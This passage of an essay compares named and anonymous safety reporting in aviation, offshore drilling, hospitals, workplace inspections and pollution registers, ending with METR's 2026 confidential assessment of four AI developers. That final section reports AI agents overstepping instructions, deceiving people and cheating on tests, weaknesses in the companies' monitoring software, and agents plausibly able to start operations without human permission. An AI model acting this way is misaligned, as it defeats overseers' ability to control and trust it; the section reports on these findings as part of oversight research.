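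A common indicator even made the airport look safer than average. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, commands them to climb or descend. From February 2020 to February 2025, the system gave 13.9 of these commands per 10,000 flights near Reagan, compared with 21.7 nationwide. But it does not give them below about 900 feet, so the indicator could not count conflicts in the last part of an approach, where this collision happened.

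The weaker traffic warnings still work at lower altitudes. Helicopters set off 5,328 of them in airliners near Reagan from 2021 to 2024, but only 78 commands to climb or descend. About half of the airliners using the airport did not record the weaker warnings in their FOQA data, and PSA did not require pilots to report them. ASIAS had identified some collision risk near two areas with bridges farther from the runways, but its data did not show the danger closer to the runways.

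### Why nobody acted

The FAA's air traffic branch had the widest access to the data. Its automated system flagged 874 risky encounters around Reagan between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. According to the NTSB, the reviewers judged the encounters subjectively and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. Regional reviewers did not normally search the voluntary reports, and nobody routinely combined the radar data to find dangerous places.

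After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The FAA did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused, partly because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

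Other organisations had much less data. PSA had its own reports and the ASIAS comparisons, but not the FAA's radar figures, and it did not identify an increased risk of collision with helicopters. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, ask the FAA for data, or monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, so it did not know how often its crews flew too high. Of 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened, 260 exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

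Helicopter operators also rarely learned that they had set off an alarm in an airliner, because the FAA had no established process for telling them. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. Giving operators this feedback requires identifying the aircraft promptly, which is impossible from an industry-wide average.

AVweb reports that the NTSB identified the probable cause as the placement of the helicopter route and several organisations' failure to deal with known risks. Confidentiality contributed less. It kept useful data from some of the parties, and the NTSB concluded that limited access made the hazard harder to find. But the FAA already had the radar data, and anyone could read the ASRS reports. Naming the airlines would have added little, because the danger was in one place that many airlines used. A regular count of close encounters at each airport would have been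 more useful.

The limits on access also affected the investigation, as ASIAS gave investigators only high-level summaries of the pilots' and controllers' voluntary reports. The head of the NTSB's safety data group explained in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) that early and later estimates of close encounters conflicted. The NTSB then formed the group to find out what data existed and how people had used them.

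### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. It has since used radar and other position data to look for similar conflicts on helicopter routes elsewhere. In December 2025 it announced a single safety management system for the whole agency. ASIAS began developing and introducing modernised tools in 2025.

In January 2026 the NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters with their locations. It also asked the agency to tell the operators involved while the data are still available. It recommended that the Army set up a programme to monitor helicopter flight data and conduct a survey to find out why pilots do not file reports. It asked the DOT Office of Inspector General to audit how air traffic facilities share safety data and to publish the results.

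The FAA could build much of the public database from its own radar data. It would not need to publish airlines' flight-recorder files or employees' reports, so pilots would have no new reason to withhold reports.

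## Offshore oil and gas: anonymous company data after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. Eleven workers died, and the well spilled almost 5 million barrels of oil. Managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. That record covered accidents such as falls and crushed fingers, and was very weak evidence of the crew's ability to control a well.

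### Why a good injury record was so little use

The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023), part of a review of offshore safety since Deepwater Horizon, found that injury rates do not predict major offshore disasters. Research in construction has found that they do not reliably predict even deaths. Blowouts are also so rare that years without one are weak evidence that a rig is safe. If one rig has a 0.1% chance of a blowout each year and another has a 1% chance, their chances of going seven years without one are 99.3% and 93.2%.

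The National Academies therefore prefer to track smaller failures in the equipment and procedures that keep oil and gas contained. These failures are more frequent, but counting them doesn't directly give the probability of a disaster either, because a well has several barriers and one can fail without causing harm.

The blogger behind Bud's Offshore Energy, who worked in the federal offshore programme, rejects the claim that the industry paid too much attention to personal safety. Falls, falling objects and helicopter crashes still kill offshore workers, which is a good reason to keep counting injuries.

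### A safety body inside the industry's lobby group

In 2011 the National Commission recommended an industry-funded institute as an offshore counterpart to INPO. It wanted the institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), because it thought that a lobby group with a record of opposing safety regulation should not police safety. That year API set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. A company can drill in federal waters without joining the Center, whereas every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO.

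The government also made offshore operators adopt safety management systems based on an API standard that some had ignored while it was voluntary. Auditors check each company every three years and must cover 15% of its production and well operations. The Center runs the process for certifying these auditors, so it has a role in compulsory oversight as well as in voluntary reporting.

### What the Center counts

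Member operators and contractors send the Center their own figures, and it publishes pooled results under ten safety performance indicators. The most serious category, SPI 1, covers any event with at least one of these features:

- a death, or five or more injuries;
- a Tier 1 process safety event, as API RP 754 defines it;
- a loss of well control;
- damage of $1 million or more;
- an oil spill of at least 10,000 gallons into water.

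SPI 2 covers less severe events, such as a recordable injury or a Tier 2 release. The other categories overlap with these two. For example, SPI 3 counts the serious events that involved an equipment failure.

SPI 1 counts a fatal fall and a loss of well control as one event each, so the total mixes two kinds of safety that the 2010 accident showed to be different. Operators also reported very few SPI 1 events, with 4 for 2019, 14 for 2020 and 10 for 2021. The rate per 200,000 hours worked more than quadrupled from about 0.018 in 2019 to 0.08 in 2020, then fell by nearly half to 0.044 in 2021. The National Academies concluded that occupational injuries appeared to be driving these changes, so the changes are poor evidence about the risk of another accident like Macondo.

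One leading indicator is more informative because the Center publishes the lowest and highest results as well as the average. It measures how much of their planned critical maintenance, inspection and testing members completed. In 2021 operators averaged 89.2%, and the lowest result was 72.4%. One company therefore missed more than a quarter of this work, but its neighbours and business partners can't tell which. In the Center's first report, which covered 2013, the average was 96%, according to Oil & Gas Online's *Center For Offshore Safety Report Highlights Industry's Safety Performance* (2015), although the membership has changed since then.

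### Deaths missing from the voluntary count

Writing for API, Green (2015) highlighted in *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer* that the Center's first report showed no deaths, no losses of well control and no spills of 10,000 gallons or more. The regulator's figures for the 2013 fiscal year, which cover all companies in federal waters, show three deaths and nine losses of well control. They are consistent with the Center's figure for large spills, because the year's reported spills of more than a barrel totaled 42 barrels, or less than 1,800 gallons. The two sets of figures cover slightly different periods and different companies, so the gap does not prove that any member withheld an event. But the Center's figures would have badly misled anyone who took them to describe the whole industry.

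Deaths allow a better comparison because they are hard to hide and companies must report them to the regulator. Bud's Offshore Energy compared the Center's report on 2024 with federal data.

| Year | Deaths in the Center's report | Occupational deaths in federal data |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 4 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 0 | 5 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 12 |

Most of the gap comes from incomplete membership in the Center. All five deaths in 2022 happened at facilities run by non-members, four of them in one helicopter crash, and the missing death in 2021 was at Fieldwood, another non-member. The blog does not explain the two missing deaths from 2020. But the 2024 death happened during an operation for a member. The Center's rules on which work counts might explain its absence, but it is the only case in the table that suggests under-reporting rather than incomplete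 membership.

Members accounted for about 60% of hours worked in federal waters in 2019, just over two-thirds in 2020 and 78% in 2024. If deaths were proportional to hours, members would have had roughly eight of the twelve deaths. Members may really be safer than other companies, but the numbers are too small to be sure, and a single crash accounts for a third of the deaths.

### The companies that stayed out

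According to the same blog, the operators outside the Center include LLOG, Cantium, Walter, W&T, many small Gulf companies, and Cox, which had by far the most violations in 2024. Helmerich & Payne and Valaris are the only drilling contractors that are members. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, is not a member, so the Center records its accidents only when Transocean is working for a member. No production contractors are members, although they do most of the platform work in shallow water.

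Some of the weakest operators seem to have stayed out, which is the opposite of adverse selection. For a small company, the benefits of membership may not justify the cost, especially if it is little known outside the industry and has little reputation to protect.

Compulsory audits provide some evidence on the smaller companies. Operators in water less than 650 feet deep averaged 11 deficiencies in their safety management systems, compared with 5 for deepwater operators. Shallow-water operators tend to be smaller and to use older equipment. Companies outside the Center therefore probably have weaker safety management, on average, than its members. However, the members include many of the large companies that drill the high-pressure deepwater wells, where a blowout would do the most damage.

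### Company results under a code

The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) has collected accident data from its members worldwide since 1985. IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026) gives results by region, type of work and company, with a code in place of each company's name. Readers can therefore see how far apart the best and worst companies are. In its *Safety data reporting user guide* (2026), IOGP promises to remove all company identifiers before publication. As with ICCA's blinded data, a well-informed reader might still guess some of the names.

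IOGP's staff know which company sent which data. According to a draft report by IOGP (2026), they and a committee of members check each submission, but the committee sees only coded data. If a figure looks wrong and the company cannot confirm it, the staff may leave it out. These checks can catch a misplaced decimal point or an implausible rate, but they are unlikely to catch an injury that a company never recorded.

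IOGP members don't have to take part. For 2023, 58 of the 71 operating companies (82%) submitted data. IOGP lists the contributors by name, so readers can work out which members sent nothing. IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* on process safety also warns that the data may not represent the whole industry.

Members reported 32 deaths for 2024, up from 27, according to JPT's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips* (2025).

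Fatal accident rate = 32 × 100,000,000 / 4,159,000,000 = 0.77

The headline rate was 6% lower than in 2023 because reported hours had grown by 26%. Some of the extra hours may have come from a change in which companies reported, and such a change can lower a rate by itself. Offshore work made up only 28% of the hours, so the rate mostly reflects safety on land.

### SafeOCS: a statistics agency as data custodian

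In 2013 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the federal offshore safety regulator, asked the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) to collect confidential reports of near misses. BTS runs the programme, SafeOCS, under a confidentiality law, CIPSEA, which protects the data from lawsuits, state open-records laws and freedom of information requests. A trade association can't offer this protection, because a court can order it to hand over its files. The law makes p, the chance of exposure in the earlier inequality, about as small as it can be.

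In the voluntary part of SafeOCS, companies share their own databases of accidents and near misses. The pilot involved nine companies that, according to SafeOCS, had expressed interest: six operators, two drilling companies and a service company. By May 2022, 22 companies had agreed to take part, including 16 operators that had produced about 92% of the Gulf's oil and gas in 2020 and 87% in 2021. SafeOCS published totals from these databases, but without hours worked or another measure of activity, so outsiders could not calculate rates.

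Other SafeOCS reports are compulsory. Since 2016 operators have had to report failures of blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that seal a well in an emergency, and they could send these reports to SafeOCS. According to Petroleum News' *Blowout preventer safety report from BSEE*, 18 of 25 Gulf operators reported a total of 1,129 component failures in 2017. The other seven may have had none or may not have reported them.

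Later counts are just as ambiguous. Operators reported 633 failures in 2020 and 389 in 2021, a fall of 39%, while the number of new wells fell by less than 10%. Most of the failures were minor, and operators found more than 85% of them when the equipment was not in use.

The reports on safety valves in production wells are clearer evidence because the statistics bureau could check them against other records, including violations found by inspectors. It estimated that companies had failed to report almost 35% of valve failures in 2019 and more than 41% in 2020. Reporting was compulsory and confidential, so fear of exposure can hardly explain the missing reports. The law allows the bureau to use the reports only for statistics, so it cannot tell the regulator which companies to punish for failing to report. Strong confidentiality also lowers q, the chance that someone catches a company concealing.

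In 2022 BSEE proposed that operators send reports of blowout preventer failures directly to it, so that it would receive them sooner. But in 2026 SafeOCS was still instructing operators to send them to the statistics bureau.

### Measuring participation

Before 2010, BSEE's predecessor, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had its own voluntary scheme. MMS's *OCS Performance Measures Program* describes 20 yearly measures that the agency agreed with the industry and the Coast Guard in 1997. Operators could compare themselves with industry averages, but reporting of hours worked seems to have been patchy. The regulator made the reports compulsory in 2010, and BSEE (2025) shows how coverage changed.

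| Scheme | Participants | Share of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Offshore Safety | Members only | 60% of hours in 2019, 78% in 2024 |
| IOGP | 58 of 71 operating members for 2023 | Not known for the industry as a whole |
| SafeOCS, voluntary part | 9 companies in the pilot, 22 by May 2022 | 92% of Gulf production in 2020, 87% in 2021 |
| Compulsory federal form | 91 companies for 2010, 52 for 2024 | 84.5% of production in federal waters for 2010, 99.3% for 2024 |

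The federal form covered 96% of production in its second year and at least 98% from 2014. The number of participating companies fell over the period, but only because the industry had fewer companies. Participation would have looked as if it was failing if only the number of companies had been reported.

A scheme's share of production can overstate its coverage, because it can include nearly all the oil and still miss many of the places where equipment fails. At the end of 2021, about 39 companies were producing oil and gas in federal waters, so 16 operators could supply around 90% of output while more than half the companies stayed out. Each deepwater platform produces a lot, but about 96% of the Gulf's platforms stood in less than 500 feet of water, and these averaged almost 38 years old. More than 79% of the reported valve failures were on low-production wells in shallow water.

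The federal form had much better coverage than the valve reports, although both were compulsory. Each company files one form a year, so the regulator notices immediately if one is missing, but it has no similar way to spot an unreported valve failure. BSEE's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) now contains only the figures companies submitted on the form, because readers had confused them with the regulator's own records of incidents and inspections.

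### The National Academies' verdict and the Center's case

The National Academies said that SafeOCS had made considerable progress and that the trends in the Center's data were mixed. They judged that the industry's data were not yet good enough to estimate its risk of a major accident, so any assessment would have to rely on qualitative evidence and expert judgement. They asked for more complete reporting, especially on process safety.

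The Center makes a different case for its work, based on learning rather than measurement. According to its director, Russell Holmes, members submit one-page accounts of real incidents, called Safety Shares, which the Center publishes without company names. A crew about to work in a confined space can read what went wrong on a similar job. Holmes argues that anonymity encourages companies to share, which is plausible, since others can learn from a corroded pipe without knowing who owned it. But anyone can download the accounts for free, so a company can benefit without contributing.

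Holmes also credits the programme with measurable results. In 2023, members reported no deaths, a fourth consecutive annual decline in serious incidents, and 51% fewer lifting incidents than in 2020. Federal data also show no deaths from occupational accidents that year. However, a four-year decline is hard to reconcile with the rise in SPI 1 events from 4 in 2019 to 14 in 2020. The lifting comparison also starts from 2020, when the rate of such incidents peaked. According to Bud's Offshore Energy, companies in federal waters had 152 fires in 2023, the most since 1996, although the official definition includes minor grease fires in the galley.

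The blog's author wants an independent data custodian, compulsory participation and audits of what companies submit. He would also name the companies responsible for SPI 1 and SPI 2 events. This would reveal little new about many serious accidents in American waters, because the regulator's public incident files already list the operator and facility. Inspection results also identify companies. *2024 safety compliance Chevron leads the pack* (Bud's Offshore Energy, 2025) gives a Gulf average of 0.47 violations per facility inspection, compared with 0.32 for Arena and 0.26 for Murphy. Outsiders cannot always combine these records into a full history of one company, and the regulator keeps private the company profiles it compiles for its own inspections.

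## Hospitals, workplaces and pollution registers: what changes when results carry names

A group of employers or a government published the hospital ratings, the press releases about dangerous workplaces and the federal pollution register, and the hospitals and companies could not keep their names out. Although these are not voluntary industry codes, most of them let researchers isolate the effect of naming, which nobody could do for American nuclear operators or airlines. Two studies found that naming made organisations work harder on safety. Other evidence shows how an organisation can improve its published figures without becoming safer.

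### Wisconsin hospitals with published, private or no results

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative through which employers around Madison, Wisconsin, buy health care, published *QualityCounts*, a safety report on 24 local hospitals. The report used deaths and complications, adjusted for how ill the patients were, to rate each hospital as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected. It listed the hospitals from best to worst. The Alliance distributed the report with the Madison newspaper, and employers sent it to their workers' homes.

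Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared these hospitals with the state's other 98 general hospitals, which they randomly assigned to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. They dropped seven hospitals for inadequate data and counted 115 remaining, although the three groups in their table of hospital characteristics (24, 41 and 46) add up to 111. About nine months after the public report came out, they asked managers what their hospitals were doing to improve. *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), by the same researchers, covers the hospitals' results after two years.

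| Outcome | Published | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in obstetrics, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in cardiac care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor obstetric scores that were working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals with poor obstetric scores that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | two-thirds of 15 | almost two-thirds of 12 |

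The hospitals considered bleeding after birth a major cause of the poor obstetric scores. The percentages in the third row correspond to about 7 of 8 hospitals, 4 of 15 and 1 of 11. Hospitals that received a private report had the same details of their own results as the named hospitals, so ignorance of their poor scores cannot explain why so few of them acted. But the private report contained less about how other hospitals had done, so some of the difference may come from seeing the comparison rather than from publication.

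The extra effort went into the areas that the report covered. When asked where they had worked hardest over the past year, managers in all three groups gave similar answers, such as pain control and preventing falls. Naming hospitals therefore did not appear to draw effort away from other kinds of safety, although a question about general priorities could easily miss a small shift.

The named hospitals expected the report to affect their public image but not their market share, and they were right. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays and found no movement of patients from low-rated to high-rated hospitals. Most doctors in the area worked with a single hospital, so changing hospitals would usually have meant changing doctors too. But people remembered the ratings. Before publication, 40% of those surveyed correctly named a lower-rated hospital. Shortly afterwards, 63% of those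 who had seen or heard about the report could, and after two years 46%. Concern about their reputation alone seems to have been enough to make hospitals act.

### How far the hospital results can be trusted

The researchers did not choose the 24 named hospitals at random; they randomised only the comparison between private reports and no report. The named hospitals resembled the others in size and earlier performance, but the Alliance had been pressing for better care in its area, which may have made them more ready to respond.

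Hospitals with unusually bad scores tend to improve by chance in the next period. That would have happened in all three groups, so it does not explain why the named hospitals improved more. But only eight of the named hospitals had scored poorly, so one or two different results would have changed the comparison considerably.

In a second analysis, which gave more weight to large hospitals, hospitals with private reports improved more than those with none, but named hospitals improved no more than those with private reports. This was because one large regional hospital in the named group fell from "as expected" to "worse than expected". Without it, the named hospitals again improved most, but leaving out a hospital because it got worse is hard to justify when the purpose is to find out whether naming works. The evidence that naming led hospitals to make more effort is therefore stronger than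 the evidence that it made patients safer than private feedback did.

The ratings also depended on hospital records. Hibbard and colleagues asked managers at the named hospitals how their scores would improve. Most (62%) mentioned better care, but 15% said the scores would improve only because of changes in coding, meaning how staff record diagnoses and complications. Such a change can be honest, because a hospital that fails to record how ill its patients are looks worse than it is. But a hospital could also raise its rating by recording fewer of its complications. Coding probably doesn't account for the whole improvement, though, because the hospitals whose obstetric ratings rose had reported an average of 5.7 improvement activities, compared with 2.6 at those whose ratings stayed the same.

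The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, counted nearly a dozen studies and also concluded that public reporting fairly consistently encourages work on quality. A later Wisconsin initiative published results for groups of doctors. According to the Commonwealth Fund, a health foundation, the groups improved in many areas, including breast cancer screening, but had to set priorities because they could not act on every published measure.

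### Press releases above a $40,000 penalty

OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, adopted a common rule for publicizing violations in May 2009. If an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, the regional office was supposed to send local newspapers and trade publications a press release naming the employer and describing its violations. Only about 1% of inspections led to penalties that large.

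Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being a bad employer. A workplace with a penalty of $41,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $39,000, but only the first was supposed to get a press release. If later outcomes differ sharply between workplaces just above and just below the threshold, the publicity is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

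The comparison would fail if employers or inspectors had pushed penalties to one side of the threshold. But OSHA had not announced the threshold publicly, and Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* found no unusual cluster of penalties on either side. The two groups of workplaces also had similar histories.

Johnson then looked at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, whose managers were likely to see the news. OSHA inspectors normally found 2.3 violations per visit at these neighbours. Over the next three years, they found 0.40 fewer near workplaces just above the threshold than near those just below it. But regional offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. The effect of an actual press release is therefore about four times larger:

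0.40 / 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations, and 1.7 / 2.3 ≈ 73%

The standard errors in Johnson's online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming* imply a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations. The upper end exceeds the 2.3 violations that inspectors normally found, so the study shows that violations fell, but only roughly by how much. The effect shrank with distance, to about 37% within ten kilometres and 30% within 50.

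Inspectors can count violations only where they inspect, and many inspections follow an accident or a complaint. If publicity prevented accidents at the most dangerous workplaces, inspectors would visit fewer of them, and the workplaces they did inspect would look safer on average. Johnson therefore also examined inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Penalties fell by roughly 43% in these inspections, close to the 45% fall across all inspections, although the 43% estimate was less certain. He also found fewer injuries after press releases.

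The effect on the named employers is less clear. Later inspections found fewer violations, but when Johnson left out visits that followed accidents, complaints or referrals, the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### The equivalent of 210 inspections

Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) reports the figures behind the estimate. In the three years after a typical press release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 31 miles (50 kilometres), and violations were 30% lower. An earlier study had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%.

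311 × 0.30 / 0.48 ≈ 194

The difference from 210 presumably comes from rounding. The 2017 draft gave a figure of at least 40, so the estimate depends heavily on how widely one assumes the effect spreads. It also includes a press release's effect on neighbours but an inspection's effect only on the inspected workplace. If ordinary inspections also frighten neighbours into compliance, 210 is too high. But the earlier study's estimates for an inspection ranged from 28% to 48%, and using a lower value would raise the figure. The figure is better read as a sign that publicity can cost very little relative to its effect than as a measure of how many inspections one press release is worth.

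Edwin Foulke, who headed OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things influence safety for a press release to get so much credit. He expected any effect to be short-lived, but Johnson estimated that the effect on nearby workplaces was about as large in the third year as in the first six months. Foulke's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that an employer with a hundred small violations and a total penalty of $5,000 would escape publicity, even if its safety problems were worse than those of an employer with one expensive violation.

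Publicity also worked only where somebody could act on it. Within ten kilometres of a named workplace, violations fell by about 1.8 per inspection in counties with many unionised workplaces and not at all in counties with few. Johnson attributes this to unions giving workers the power to demand safer conditions after bad news. Customers can apply pressure too. In an example from Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. This fits King and Lenox's view that a code needs informed outsiders who can punish bad companies, and suggests a table of named results will achieve little if its readers have no such power. OSHA later dropped the policy under the Trump administration, according to Safety+Health.

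### Surgeons who avoid the sickest patients

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted these "report cards" for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows more about how ill that patient is than the states' data show.

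Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 people a year. Ninety have a 2% risk of dying, and the state's formula predicts this correctly. The other ten have a 10% risk, but the formula predicts only 5% because it leaves out part of their illness. The surgeon can expect 2.8 deaths and the formula predicts 2.3, so a competent surgeon looks 22% worse than average. Refusing those ten patients would make the surgeon look average without any improvement in skill.

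In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested whether this happened, using 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. They measured how ill patients were by hospital spending on each patient in the year before treatment, and compared the trend in New York and Pennsylvania with the trend in other states.

| Average hospital spending in the year before treatment, change from 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
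|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% |
| All heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |

Hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who has a heart attack, so heart attack patients serve as a comparison group. Spending rose among heart attack patients everywhere but fell among bypass patients in the two states with report cards, which suggests that surgeons there had shifted towards healthier patients. The comparison with all other states may exaggerate the shift, since spending also fell by 1.6% among bypass patients in three neighbouring states without report cards. After adjusting for other differences, Dranove and colleagues estimated that report cards made the average bypass patient about 4% to 5% less ill, as measured by spending.

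One benefit of report cards was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. But the number of bypass operations rose only among healthier patients, and patients waited longer for some treatments. Overall, the researchers found higher costs and worse health, especially among sicker patients, and concluded that the report cards did more harm than good in the short run. In an earlier survey that they cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said that because of report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

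These surgeons could report every result truthfully and still make the published death rate misleading by changing whom they treated. A company could do something similar by giving its most dangerous work to a contractor whose injuries appear in another company's figures.

### The dispute over the heart-surgery results

Earlier studies of New York had reached almost the opposite conclusion. They found dramatic improvements in care after the report cards appeared, and some described how poorly rated hospitals changed their methods. Dranove and colleagues replied that this research followed only people who had surgery. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, deaths after surgery fall even when deaths among all heart patients rise. Dranove and colleagues studied everyone who had a heart attack, so they could include the patients whom surgeons refused.

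That addresses the main weakness of the earlier work, but their own evidence comes from two states and relies on the assumption that nothing else changed cardiac care there at the same time. Their data also end about two years after Pennsylvania's first report card, and a hospital may need longer than that to retrain staff or replace a surgeon. They acknowledged anecdotal evidence that providers had taken steps to improve.

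Later research did not settle whether public report cards help patients. According to the Healthcare Economist blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), Chen and Meinecke found in 2012 that report cards led to both patient selection and better care. The post says Dranove and colleagues found the same two effects but judged that patients were worse off on balance. It adds that selection by surgeons is hard to measure once results are public, because patients are choosing hospitals and surgeons at the same time. Both effects can occur together because the same published score rewards a surgeon for operating better and for avoiding difficult patients.

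### Testing the pollution register with monitors and digits

The pollution studies of Responsible Care use the Toxics Release Inventory, a register that names each plant but relies on figures from the companies themselves. The law does not require plants to install instruments to measure their releases, so many of the figures are engineers' estimates. Errors in the figures could affect the studies too.

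*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the emissions that plants reported to the register with chemical concentrations recorded by government air monitors. For some chemicals, plants reported large reductions that the monitor readings did not match.

Their second test used Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many sets of naturally occurring numbers:

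Share of numbers that begin with digit d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. A steadily growing quantity has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer with 1 as its first digit than with 9. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly. If the monitors' readings for a chemical follow the law and the plants' reports do not, the reports are suspect. De Marchi and Hamilton found this mismatch for lead and nitric acid, which are both heavily regulated.

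Neither test proves that managers at a particular plant lied. Air monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from businesses too small to report, and there are few monitors near most plants. Rounding and standard estimation formulas can disturb the pattern of first digits even when nobody intends to deceive. The tests also can't show that publishing names caused the errors, because there is no version of the register without names for comparison. Managers who fear the regulator have a reason to understate their plant's lead emissions even if the public never sees the figures.

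### Who produces the figures matters

Naming most clearly affected employers' safety efforts in the OSHA study, where government inspectors counted the violations and employers could not alter the count. In Wisconsin, a state agency supplied the data, but hospitals had written the underlying records, and some expected to gain by coding them differently. Surgeons could influence their results by choosing which patients to treat, and plants calculated their own emissions. Organisations with more control over their figures can more easily respond to publicity by changing the figures instead of their practices.

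None of these studies compares the honesty of the same organisation's reports with and without its name, so they do not show that naming makes reports less honest overall. They support the narrower conclusion that naming can strengthen both the motive to improve and the motive to misstate. The earlier condition for honest reporting also suggests that naming strengthens the motive to misstate. For the hypothetical firm with $10 million at stake and a one-in-ten chance of being caught concealing, the penalty would have to exceed $98 million if its name were published, compared with $3 million if it had a 5% chance of being identified.

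Removing company names from tables such as the American Chemistry Council's would give companies less reason to misstate their figures, but it would not reveal careless counts. Whether or not a scheme names companies, someone outside each company needs to compare a sample of its returns with inspection records, instrument readings or other evidence that the company did not produce.

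## AI developers: METR's confidential assessment of four companies

In early 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a confidential pilot and published one report on all four. The report gave a judgement about risk, whereas the older schemes gave an aggregate figure that readers could follow from year to year. But METR also tested the companies' models itself, so some of its evidence did not depend on what the companies chose to report.

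The idea dates from 2025. In a November progress report, METR (2025) described its plan to assess each company periodically and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. This work is separate from the developers' own exchange of threat information.

### What the companies supplied

The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.

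METR could check some of this information. Its *Progress Report March* (2026) lists six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and eight open-ended challenges among its evidence on what the models could do. If a company had understated its model's abilities, these tests might well have revealed it.

Other information was harder to verify. Companies privately reported incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had overstepped their instructions or deceived people. An outsider can investigate a reported incident but can't easily tell whether the company left others out. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. These statements matter because reading a model's reasoning is one way to monitor it.

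### From four private reports to one public report

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and could ask METR to remove a detail or print it without naming the company. METR based the public report on the information the companies had approved, public sources and its own tests. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR published the report on 19 May.

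METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

No company had the right to approve the public report. This gave METR more independence than some of its earlier agreements, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. Companies could not delete unwelcome conclusions, but they still controlled the evidence about themselves and could remove details that would have made those conclusions more convincing.

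### Which findings named a company

The report names the four participants, but its overall conclusion applies to them as a group. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality, but its summary does not name the companies with the weakest systems. METR also used a single chart for incidents the companies reported privately, incidents from public documents, and cases of cheating in its own tests.

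Leaving out names gives little anonymity when there are only four companies. A reader who knows the industry well enough to rule out two of them has a 50% chance of guessing which of the other two an unattributed detail describes.

The report does name the company in one set of findings. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software it uses to monitor its agents, and found weaknesses. A member of Anthropic's staff had proposed this work separately from the pilot, and the report presents the results alongside information Anthropic supplied. The public could therefore read about weaknesses only at the company that gave METR the closest look at its monitoring. By Lenox's argument, this would discourage openness, but it did not discourage OpenAI, at least. METR's *Updates* records that in October 2026 METR published the results of a similar three-week test of OpenAI's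 monitoring, which also found new vulnerabilities.

### Leaving without anyone knowing

A company could leave the pilot silently and for any reason until it approved the release of its non-public information. This would have been most useful to a company with a bad private report. If five companies had started and the one with the weakest safeguards had withdrawn after reading METR's findings, the public would have seen a report on the other four, with no sign that a fifth had taken part. The industry would have looked safer than it was.

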